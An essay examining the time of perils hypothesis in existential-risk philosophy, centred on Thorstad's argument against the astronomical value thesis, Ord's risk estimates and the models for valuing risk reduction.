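# The time of perils hypothesis, advanced AI and the critics

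## What the time of perils hypothesis claims

The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that the risk of an existential catastrophe is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. The debate about the hypothesis mostly concerns priorities. Many philosophers hold that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this view the astronomical value thesis. He argues that anyone who also thinks present risk is high needs the time of perils hypothesis to defend the thesis, and that the support for the hypothesis is weak.

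### Catastrophe, and risk per century

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes two ways of losing that potential without dying out: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world indefinitely. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

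Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe in a stated period, here usually a century. It is easy to confuse the risk this century with the risk in every century. If a one-in-six risk applies to this century alone, humanity has a five-in-six chance of reaching the next one, and nothing follows about later centuries. If it applies to every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and the chance of surviving twenty is under 3%. In general, with a constant risk r per century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N, and the average wait before catastrophe is about 1/r centuries.

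Anyone who thinks that risk is high this century and that humanity can expect a future of a million centuries has to believe the time of perils hypothesis, which is that risk will fall a long way.

### From Sagan to Ord

Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, imagined a story that might play out on many planets. Intelligent life appears, discovers that nature has laws, and almost at once builds devices that can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils". Others perish. Sagan thought that Earth was going through its own time of perils. The dangers he listed included nuclear weapons, greenhouse warming and biological warfare combined with molecular biology, and he noted that people had recognised most of them only recently.

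Sagan also answered an opposing argument from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who reasoned that people alive today probably occupy no special place in the history of their species. From the age of the species alone, Gott inferred that humans would last no more than 8 million years and no less than 12 years, each limit at 97.5% confidence. Sagan found this "vaporish". He argued that the present is not a typical moment, because humans have just acquired the means both to destroy themselves and to leave their planet. He concluded that their near future is bleaker than Gott's figures imply, and their distant future, if they survive to reach it, is brighter. These two claims make up most of the time of perils hypothesis, though Sagan put no numbers on either.

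The philosopher Derek Parfit had come to a similar view before Sagan's book appeared. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history" and said that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these passages and notes that Parfit never argued for the claim in print. His one argument, given in a 2015 talk, was that the danger will ease once people have spread to other planets.

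Ord developed the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). "The Precipice" is his name for Sagan's time of perils, which he dates from the first atomic explosion in 1945. The book is also the source of the most widely used estimates of existential risk.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| All sources together | 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
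| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes together | 1 in 10,000 |

Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers or humanity intend; unaligned AI does not.

Some of these figures are much better supported than others. The one for natural causes rests on an argument that Ord explained to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. Had the natural risk been 1% per century, the chance of surviving so long would have been about two in a billion. The human record alone suggests a natural risk below roughly one in 2,000 per century, and Ord uses the fossil record to lower the figure to one in 10,000. No such argument is possible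 for dangers that are a few decades old or have yet to arrive. For AI, Ord multiplies two judgements: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

Ord says his numbers are meant to give the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an online commentary on the book, questions whether even that is too confident. It also points out that "unaligned AI" is ambiguous. For example, the term might or might not cover AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner. In February 2024, Ord reviewed the four best-known risks in *The Precipice Revisited* and reported that none had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI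 was mixed.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis combines three claims: existential risk is high now, the period of high risk is short, and risk afterwards is very low and stays low. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others.

**Risk is high now.** Thorstad uses the term "existential risk pessimism" for the view that risk this century is very high, and for the sake of argument he sets this risk (r) at 20%. That is close to Ord's estimate of one in six and to the median estimate of 19% for extinction by 2100 among participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. But Robert Wiblin, interviewing Ord, reported that MacAskill had argued for a figure under 1%.

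**The period is short.** Risk stays high for a perilous period of N centuries. Ord argues that this period can last only a handful of centuries, since nobody survives many centuries of risk at this level. This shows that the period must end soon, but it could end in catastrophe. The hypothesis makes the further claim that if humanity survives, risk will soon fall. Thorstad uses a comparison to show why "soon" matters. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, has every reason to put effort into surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a whole year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time.

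**Risk afterwards is very low and stays low.** Ord calls this existential security. He notes that at a steady risk of one in a million per century, humanity would last about a million centuries on average, and longer if each century were slightly safer than the last. A fall from 20% to 1% falls far short by that standard, because it leaves an average of only a hundred centuries. Thorstad's models of the value at stake also require a post-peril risk (r_l) well below 1%.

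Some definitions leave this last part out. The *Time of perils* entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, describes the hypothesis as the view that we are living in a period of unusually high existential risk. One could agree with that and still expect risk to settle permanently at 2% per century. The researcher Carl Shulman, whom the entry quotes, holds a stronger view. He thinks it quite likely that the rate of catastrophe will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and he lists several future technologies as his reasons.

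The claims are also in tension. Pessimists think risk is high because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, as Thorstad observes. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore need a separate reason to expect risk to fall.

### The hinge of history

People often confuse the time of perils hypothesis with a related claim that grew out of Parfit's phrase, the hinge of history claim. MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. His version of the hinge of history claim is that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

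That is a claim about influence, whereas the time of perils hypothesis is about risk, and either could be true without the other. Risk could be high this century and fall afterwards without anybody being able to change the odds, which would make this a time of perils in which nobody has any special influence. The present could also be extraordinarily influential without being especially perilous, if extinction is unlikely but some technology (AI is the usual candidate) will soon let whoever controls it fix their values in place for the rest of history. MacAskill calls this the Value Lock-In view. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become so stable that they could last for millions of years.

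MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is quite unlikely. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that a given person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of ten million, while a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance provides a factor of about three. He says informal arguments about future technology cannot plausibly be that much stronger as evidence. He adds that people's ability to do good has grown along with their knowledge since at least 1600, so later generations will probably have more influence than this one.

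Ord replies, in his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, that the probability should be weighted towards early centuries rather than spread evenly over all the centuries to come, because humanity can go extinct only once and an early decisive event leaves no room for a later one. About 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so Ord arrives at a probability of roughly one in 20. He objects that an even spread would make extinction this century almost impossible merely because the future might be long. MacAskill answers that Ord's method would have predicted that the most influential people very probably lived in the past, and Ord accepts that it gives strange results when applied backwards. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

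Ord seems to have the stronger argument about risk. Whether someone can build a pathogen that kills everyone depends on biology and on who has access to laboratories, not on how many people might be alive in a million years. MacAskill's point about growing knowledge does not concern the level of risk. Ord says that his claim is the narrower one, about how much existential risk there is now.

### One-off and ongoing risk

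The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes step (or transition) risk, which is run once in going through a change, from state risk, which is run for as long as a condition lasts. A patient who has an operation faces a step risk, which is behind her once she comes through it. A family living beside a river that floods faces a state risk every year, and the longer they stay, the more likely they are to lose the house.

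Much of the disagreement about the hypothesis is over whether AI is a one-off risk or a recurring one. Ord's estimate treats it as one-off, in that humanity either survives the transition to machines more intelligent than itself or does not. If that is right, risk could fall sharply without any great improvement in human conduct, because the danger would pass once the transition was over. But if every new system from every developer could turn out unaligned or fall into the wrong hands, humanity would still face the same kind of risk after surviving the first such system.

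Even if the risk from AI were a one-off, something would still have to bring the other risks down. Without AI, Ord's estimates still leave a risk of roughly 7% this century, mostly from engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers. If that risk continued every century, humanity would last about fourteen centuries on average.

### AI as the danger and the remedy

In the version of the hypothesis now common among people who worry about AI, AI is both the largest danger of the period and what ends it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, set out this version in October 2023. On its account, the danger is that someone builds and deploys powerful AI that is not aligned. If developers build aligned AI instead, it will pose no threat of its own, and it will be capable enough to block unaligned systems and deal with the other existential risks. It will also help people settle beyond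 Earth, so that no single disaster can reach everyone. Many accounts assume that this AI will be superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Rethink Priorities stresses how much this version of the hypothesis assumes. The AI has to be aligned, able to solve problems that have nothing to do with AI, and able to keep them solved indefinitely.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes the present in similar terms in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". Amodei imagines the same story unfolding on thousands of worlds, and calls the making of thinking machines the "hardest and final challenge" that a species faces. He considers humanity's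 odds good but is more guarded about what comes afterwards. He hopes that trustworthy AI can help to anticipate and prevent some of the later problems, but says there is no guarantee. He argues at length that the danger is real, but gives almost no argument that risk would then stay very low for good.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, does not address the AI version of the hypothesis. He first published his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, before the full paper went to the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. In the paper he grants his opponents a good deal, including their pessimism about present risk and their practice of ranking actions by expected value. He then examines three reasons for expecting risk to fall, namely growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space, and finds each inadequate. In a footnote he sets aside a further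 argument, that AI might end the perilous period, perhaps because a single entity able to manage existential risks would come to govern all of civilisation. He credits the idea to Bostrom, who calls a single decision-making power at the top level of the world a singleton. Thorstad writes that a response would depend on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are "difficult to address in the space of a paper".

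That is a reasonable excuse for a journal article, but it leaves a large gap. Ord's estimates attribute about three-fifths of all existential risk this century to AI, and the people most worried about AI often expect aligned AI to make the world safe. Many of Thorstad's critics have answered him with the argument he set aside.

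## Why the value of preventing catastrophe depends on the hypothesis

Arguments that reducing existential risk should be the world's first priority often rest on a short calculation. Let A be the value of humanity reaching its full potential, and let R be the total probability that it never does. The expected value of the future is (1 − R)A. If A is immense, lowering R by one part in a million is worth more than almost anything else a government or charity could do.

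Ord calls this the trivial model. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, explains why it misleads. The model assigns no value to partial success, so a civilisation that flourished for a thousand centuries and then died out would count for nothing. The more serious problem is that R covers every catastrophe that could ever happen, and is easily confused with this century's risk. Someone who removes a danger this century may only postpone the end by a century or two, which hardly changes R. This century's risk is close to R only if nearly all the danger lies in this century, which is a version of the time of perils hypothesis.

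A better model counts value century by century. Ord (2014), one of the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk, proposed one in an unpublished paper, *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*. On this model, the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and Ord used it to show what further assumptions would make the value vast. Sittler's manuscript, which later writers cite under the name Thomas Adamczewski, explains the same model at greater length, and Ord printed a brief version as an appendix to *The Precipice*. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the model to argue against the astronomical value thesis. He credits it to both Ord and Adamczewski, though Adamczewski has said that it is Ord's work and that he only explained it. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends it to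 more complex patterns of risk and to effects that last for different lengths of time.

### Constant risk

*High risk, low reward* starts from what Thorstad calls the Simple Model. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of existential catastrophe. The model also treats all existential catastrophes as extinctions, so nothing of value happens after one. Thorstad says that allowing for catastrophes short of extinction would complicate the results but would not make reducing risk more important.

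Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, and the probability of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, the value of four centuries, and at 0.1%, to 999v. At 20%, almost half of the expected value lies in the first three centuries, and the period millions of years from now adds almost nothing, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long.

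Now take an action that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. It raises the probability of surviving this century by fr. Survivors get the value of this century, v, and then face a future like the one humanity faces today, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The action is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human existence. If risk is high, the action greatly raises the chance of surviving this century, but there is not much future to gain. If risk is low, the future is long, but the action hardly changes the chance of reaching it. Ord, whom Sittler quotes, adds that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

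Since f cannot exceed 1, no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than v. Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth. This could still be enormously valuable on the trivial model, but on the Simple Model it is worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

Existential risk still matters. A 10% cut in risk is worth a tenth of all the good in a century of human life, which is a great deal by the standards of ordinary charity. Ord thought halving the risk would add half a century of civilisation in expectation, a benefit roughly in keeping with the difficulty of doing so, which might require giving up new technologies or living under much heavier surveillance. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing risk has astronomical value, but he says it could well be quite valuable at present levels of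 spending, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on reducing existential risk.

The cancellation depends on using the same number for the risk in this century and the risk in later ones. High risk now makes an action that reduces it more valuable, because there is more risk to remove, while high risk in later centuries makes the action less valuable, because there is less to save. Thorstad defines existential risk pessimism as a view about this century, but his Simple Model applies the same 20% risk to every century that follows. Pessimism about those later centuries is what lowers the value of the future in his model, and many people who are pessimistic about this century do not share it.

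### Absolute cuts and permanent cuts

Thorstad tries several changes to the Simple Model before he comes to the time of perils. One is to measure cuts in risk in percentage points. Halving a 20% risk may be much harder than halving a 2% risk, so it might seem fairer to compare a fall from 20% to 19% with a fall from 2% to 1%. If f now stands for the absolute amount of risk removed, the action is worth fv/r, so removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. This makes matters worse for the pessimist, because the same cut is worth less when risk is higher. The action is still worth at most v, because it can't remove more risk than there is. Sittler thinks fractional cuts are the more natural measure, since the last few points of any risk are usually the hardest to remove.

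Another change is to let actions lower the risk in later centuries too, as Ord thinks some do. Arms control developed for nuclear weapons might carry over to other weapons, and stable institutions for dealing with new risks could stay useful for a long time. But on the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only Nv. Even an institution that abolished existential risk for 500 years would be worth only the value of five centuries.

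What about an action that lowers the risk in every century for ever? If it cuts each century's risk by the fraction f, it is worth

[f/(1 − f)] × v/r.

With r at 20% and f at 10%, the gain is 5v/9, because risk falls from 20% to 18% per century and the value of the future rises from 4v to about 4.56v. A cut of 90% in every century would bring risk down to 2% and add 45v. Even a permanent cut is therefore worth little unless it takes risk to a very low level. A cut of 100% would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve it, and he doubts that institutions founded today will still have descendants in millions of years.

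### Growth in value

The Simple Model's least realistic assumption is probably that every century is equally valuable. Later centuries might have far more people, living longer and better lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the i-th century is worth i times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth i² times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. In an appendix he adds cubic growth, which would result if humanity spread through space at a steady speed in all directions.

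| Value of a 10% cut in this century's risk | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises them most for people who think the risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% per century should value the cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. Harris, who summarized Thorstad's paper, describes a race between improvement and accumulating risk. Under quadratic growth, the fiftieth century is worth 2,500 times as much as this one. At 20% risk, the chance of surviving through that century is about one in 70,000, so it adds only about 0.04v to the expected total.

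The cubic figure for a 20% risk, 60.5v, is harder to dismiss. Thorstad never says how much value counts as astronomical, and this figure is higher than those in several of the cases where he thinks the time of perils hypothesis helps. He answers that nobody should assume cubic growth from now on. Demographers expect the human population to shrink, a species would have to be unusually determined to expand to settle space in every direction for thousands of years, and the expansion would have to begin soon. The point about timing is the strongest, because if value stayed at v for ten centuries before cubic growth began, the action would be worth about 6.6v (calculated here from his formula).

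If risk is 20% per century and value grows exponentially at 25% per century, which is less than a quarter of one percent per year, the growth exactly offsets the risk and the sum becomes infinite. So ordinary growth would rescue the astronomical value thesis if that growth never stopped. Sittler notes that endless exponential growth is physically impossible, since in the long run a civilisation can expand no faster than a growing sphere. Thorstad makes the same point by calculating that if income per person grew at 2.1% a year from its present level of about $12,000, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

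A better objection is that value per century could rise enormously and then level off, once a civilisation was using most of the energy it could reach. The Sun gives out so much more energy than humanity now uses that, if value kept pace with energy, a later century might be worth a billion times as much as this one. Thorstad's models of steady growth do not cover this pattern, and when a reader raised it, he accepted that he had not considered it. He replied that his conclusions had held up under several kinds of growth, that he would welcome a worked model, and that even a vastly valuable future does not make an action valuable if humanity is sufficiently unlikely to achieve it. Elsewhere he questions the link between resources and value, saying that although Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is, it does not follow that Musk's life goes a million times better.

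Thorstad does not calculate the size of this effect, but it is simple to work out. Suppose risk stays at 20% forever, and after K centuries the value of a century rises permanently to M times its present level. The later centuries then add fM(1 − r)^K × v to the value of the action. If M is a billion and the rise comes after ten centuries, a 10% cut is worth about 11 million v. If it comes after fifty centuries, the cut is worth about 1,400v, and after a hundred it is back to about 0.1v.

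The objection is therefore right that the time of perils hypothesis is not strictly necessary, because an early and very large rise in value could make reducing risk astronomically valuable even if risk never fell. But anyone who relies on such a rise replaces one bold forecast with another. They have to believe that value will multiply many millions of times within a few dozen centuries, in a civilisation that still has a one-in-five chance of destroying itself every century. Thorstad's remark about Musk counts against supposing that each life could improve so much, though it does not rule out a vastly larger population. Growth on this scale would also multiply the value of surviving in a world where risk does fall.

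### A short period of danger

The change that Thorstad thinks most promising is to drop the assumption of constant risk. Risk stays at r for a perilous period of N centuries, the present one included, and then drops to a post-peril risk r_l. A civilisation that has just reached safety has a future worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l,

which is the formula of the Simple Model with the lower risk in it.

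As before, an action that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. What survival brings now has two parts. Humanity gets the value of this century and of any other perilous centuries it lives through, which is worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. And it has a chance of (1 − r)^(N−1) of surviving the rest of the perilous period and collecting V_SAFE. Multiplying both parts by fr gives Thorstad's result:

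fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The first term can never exceed v. Any astronomical value has to come from the second, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. It is large only if V_SAFE is large and humanity has a fair chance of getting that far. His figures for a present risk of 20% and a cut of 10% are these:

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
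|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

On the Simple Model the same action is worth 0.1v, so the top left figure is sixteen times higher. But even a fall in risk from 20% to 1%, which would be one of the great achievements of human history, makes a 10% cut worth less than two centuries. Risk has to fall much further before the value becomes large. Thorstad thinks that 160v might become astronomical once some growth in value is added. In the right-hand column, how safe the world eventually becomes makes almost no difference, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving until then.

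Thorstad's comparison of a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year has the same structure. At a 20% risk of death each day, the chance of surviving the weekend is 64%. Cutting Saturday's risk by a tenth raises that to 65.6%, and an extra 1.6 percentage points of chance at a long and happy life is worth some effort. At the same daily risk, the chance of surviving the year is about four in 10^36, and cutting the first day's risk by a tenth adds about one chance in 10^37 of reaching the good life at the end.

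Sittler had given a milder example several years earlier, in which risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Halving this century's risk then adds 19.5 centuries to the expected length of the future, compared with half a century if the risk never falls. This gain is big, but it would not obviously outrank every other cause. A thousand years of danger is long enough to remove much of the benefit of later safety.

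### If the danger ends this century

Thorstad's table begins at two centuries. Many people who worry about AI expect the decisive events well before 2100, which corresponds to N = 1. Thorstad does not work out this case. The figures below come from putting N = 1 into his formula, which then collapses to

fr × v/r_l.

In this formula, fr is the amount the action adds to the chance of getting through the danger, and 1/r_l is the number of centuries a safe civilisation can expect to last, counting this one. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the action adds two percentage points to the chance of survival. That is worth 20v if the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, and 20,000v if it is 0.0001%, the one-in-a-million level that Ord has used to illustrate existential security. On the Simple Model, the same action was worth 0.1v.

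Pessimism about the present now has the opposite effect, because the present risk r is in the numerator of the formula and no longer cancels. If risk this century were 2% rather than 20%, the same proportional cut would be worth 2,000v instead of 20,000v. So Thorstad set out to overturn the ordinary assumption that reducing a danger is more valuable when the danger is greater, but that assumption is correct if the danger lies almost entirely in this century.

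This holds for somewhat longer periods too. In the crucial factor, present risk enters as r(1 − r)^(N−1). A higher r leaves more risk to remove this century, but it also makes humanity less likely to survive the N − 1 dangerous centuries that follow. The product rises with r as long as r is below 1/N, and falls after that. For a perilous period of two centuries, greater pessimism raises the value of acting until the risk reaches 50% per century. For ten centuries the turning point is 10%. Someone in that position who raised their estimate of the risk from 1% to 10% should value the action about four times as highly, and someone who raised it again to 20% should value it almost a third less. (The small first term of Thorstad's formula also rises with r, so the exact turning points are slightly higher.)

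The dividing line falls at five centuries if the risk is 20%, and at six if it is Ord's one in six. Defenders of the hypothesis usually expect a shorter period of danger. Thorstad's claim that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk is therefore true of the futures he describes, in which danger continues indefinitely or for a very long time, but false of the future that many of his opponents expect. He recognises that the time of perils hypothesis would reconcile pessimism with the astronomical value thesis. In the N = 1 case, pessimism would also be a reason to accept the thesis.

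The value of the cut now depends on r_l, which must include every remaining existential risk, whatever its source. If AI never threatened humanity again but the other risks stayed at about 7%, their approximate total in Ord's estimates, the cut that was worth 20,000v would be worth about 0.3v.

### If the danger returns

The formula also assumes that once risk has fallen to r_l, it never rises again, in a future that may last a million centuries. Thorstad states this assumption but does not test it with numbers, so the following calculation is not his either.

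Suppose risk drops almost to zero after this century, but returns to 20% for one century in every hundred. The reason might be a new kind of weapon, or the decay of whatever institution had been keeping people safe. Let U be the value of surviving the present century. Survivors get this century and 99 quiet ones, worth 100v in all. Then another dangerous century begins, and with a probability of 80% they come through it and are back in the same position. So

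U = 100v + 0.8U,

and U is 500v. The action that adds two percentage points to the chance of survival is worth 10v.

Making the quiet centuries safer cannot raise the value above that limit. A risk of one in a million between the dangerous periods gives almost the same answer as a risk of one in a billion. In the long run, a 20% risk in one century out of every hundred does as much damage as a steady risk of 0.2% per century. If the danger came back only once in a thousand centuries, U would be 5,000v and the action would be worth 100v, still far below 20,000v. A civilisation can therefore be almost perfectly safe for ten thousand years at a time and still not provide what the astronomical value thesis needs.

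Whether danger is likely to return depends partly on where it comes from. Sittler contrasts two pictures. In the first, a few causes such as great-power war and pandemics account for most of the risk, so the danger is largely over once people have dealt with them. The second is Bostrom's, which compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or mixed in their effects, but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. If the urn never runs out, every draw brings a new risk, however well people have learned to handle the old ones.

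The risk from new inventions could also end because no major technologies are left to invent. Ord uses "technological maturity" for the state of a society that has developed every possible major technology and survived using them. The chance of reaching it depends heavily on how many dangerous technologies come first. If 500 technologies along the way each carried an independent 1% risk of destroying civilisation, that chance would be about 0.7%. This route to safety is therefore very unlikely to work unless dangerous inventions are few or people become much better at surviving them.

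These calculations treat the later level of risk as known, though in practice anyone estimating it would have to consider several possible levels. They still show what any proposed reason for expecting risk to fall would need to establish.

The value of preventing catastrophe depends on how soon the period of danger would end. At a risk of 20% per century, each further century of danger reduces the crucial factor by a fifth, so a process that takes a thousand years to end the danger would lose almost nine-tenths of its value.

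The value of surviving the perilous period depends on how low the combined risk from all sources falls afterward. Each tenfold reduction in that risk makes survival about ten times as valuable.

The value of surviving this century depends on how long the safety that follows would last. If a 20% risk returns at intervals, surviving this century is worth at most five times the length of the interval. For survival to be worth a million centuries, each period of safety would have to last about 20 million years, and no human institution has lasted more than a small fraction of that.

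## Risk falls because humanity grows wiser and governs better

The oldest reason for expecting risk to fall is that people will become wise enough to handle the power they have acquired. Sagan thought the dangers of the age came from science and technology, but more fundamentally from humans becoming powerful without becoming equally wise. He warned that a species that gathers "only power and not wisdom" will surely destroy itself.

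Ord quotes Sagan and agrees with the diagnosis, but he does not conclude that humanity should hold back technology in general. Almost nobody wants to do that, and without better technology natural disasters would eventually destroy humanity. His hope therefore depends on humanity growing wiser.

### What growing wiser would mean

Bostrom writes that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede, insights accumulate and people get used to thinking about abstract probabilities and global risks. He presents this as an optimist's view rather than his own, and even the optimist does not claim that saner people would be enough to end the danger.

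Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that can acquire what he calls civilizational virtues, such as prudence, patience, compassion, fairness and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity as a whole could become more patient even if the average person did not.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mainly objects that these arguments lack detail. Sagan and Ord say little about what it means for humanity to become wise, why anyone should expect wisdom to grow dramatically, or how that growth would reduce risk quickly and by a large amount. The trends that Bostrom's optimist hopes for are familiar and moderate, and they might well lead people to take existential risk more seriously, but the astronomical value thesis requires risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

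The complaint is fair, although Ord has given a rough sequence elsewhere. People come to see existential risk as a serious moral matter, international norms follow, and then treaties and institutions. He expects substantial progress within decades, which would be soon enough. But listing helpful steps gives no reason to think humanity will take them, and the record so far is mixed. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell for decades after 1986, and efforts to cut carbon emissions have made the worst climate scenarios less likely. Yet Ord warned in 2024 that nuclear stockpiles would probably start to grow again. He also concluded from Covid that people unite against a common threat for a few months and then divide along the old political lines.

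### Does unity have a ceiling?

Thorstad tests Ord's idea on two of the virtues, beginning with unity. A country acting alone weighs existential risk by the harm to its own people and their descendants, while a unified humanity would weigh the harm to everyone. For a country with at least 5% of the world's population, unity would therefore make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important. Thorstad says this is "nothing to sneeze at" but far less than the pessimist needs, since a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000.

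Only India and China hold at least 5% of the world's population, though he writes that many countries do. The United States has about 4%, so its factor is about 24, and China's is about six. The error does not hurt his argument, because these two countries lead in AI and both factors are far below 2,000.

The step from importance to risk is weaker. Thorstad shows that there is a limit to how much unity can raise the decision-maker's stake, and infers that its effect on risk is limited too. He does not model the connection between stake and risk, but a few simple cases show how it might work.

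Suppose a government spends on safety until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If each extra billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, the risk at which the government stops spending is inversely proportional to its stake. A stake twenty times as large would then reduce a 20% risk to 1%. If risk instead halves each time spending doubles, the final risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the stake, and 20% falls only to about 4.5%. Thorstad's factor of twenty is an upper limit on the reduction in both cases, and in the second the reduction is well below that limit.

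However, safety can't always be bought in small amounts. A safeguard might cost $10 trillion and cut the risk from 20% to 0.01%. A country that values avoiding catastrophe at $40 trillion would gain only about $8 trillion from the safeguard, so it wouldn't buy it. A union with twenty times as much at stake would gain about $160 trillion, so it would. In this example, a twentyfold rise in the stake reduces the risk by a factor of two thousand. Nobody knows whether safeguards like this exist for the main dangers, but if they do, Thorstad's ceiling does not apply to them.

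Unity could also remove a danger without making anyone care more about it. Two rival powers may both rush to build AI because each fears that the other will get there first. If they became one decision-maker, they would have no rival to race against, and the risk would fall regardless of how many people each government served.

Ord thinks that great-power war may account for as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. If so, ending it would lower his total estimate from one in six (about 17%) to 15%. Ending competition over AI might reduce the risk much more. But even if unity removed all the risk from AI, the 7% from other dangers would remain. Agreement between governments would help with some of these, but it would not by itself stop a small group with a laboratory from causing a catastrophe.

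Thorstad's arithmetic shows that greater concern alone is unlikely to be enough, though it does not prove that unity could lower risk only twentyfold. Anyone relying on unity therefore needs to say which safeguards a united world would adopt and which rivalries it would end.

### Patience and the voters

Patience has no such limit, because there may be vastly more future people than present ones. In Thorstad's terms, humanity becomes more patient when governments give more weight to the interests of future people. Many now give them too little weight, because short election cycles reward quick results and future people can't vote. Some countries have tried to correct this with citizens' assemblies that represent future generations or commissioners who protect their interests, and Thorstad accepts that such reforms have drawn more attention to climate risk.

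He doubts that they could go far enough. The pessimist must explain how a largely impatient population could become patient enough as a group to make great sacrifices, mainly for people in the far future. He argues that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

Thorstad is probably right that no electorate would accept large and permanent sacrifices for people living millions of years from now. Democracies do sometimes limit their own power, for example by letting an independent central bank set interest rates, but those arrangements require little sacrifice from voters in most years, and voters can undo them.

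The early part of the fall in risk may not need much patience. If the risk this century is 20%, and much of it lies in the next few decades, it threatens people who are already alive, so even voters who cared only about themselves and their children would have good reason to pay for a large reduction. But once risk has fallen to 0.01% per century, a living person is far more likely to die on the roads, and self-interested voters would see little reason to spend more. A further fall to one in a million would have to come from concern for distant generations, or from something that does not depend on voters. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that people will keep lowering a small risk than against the claim that they will lower a high one.

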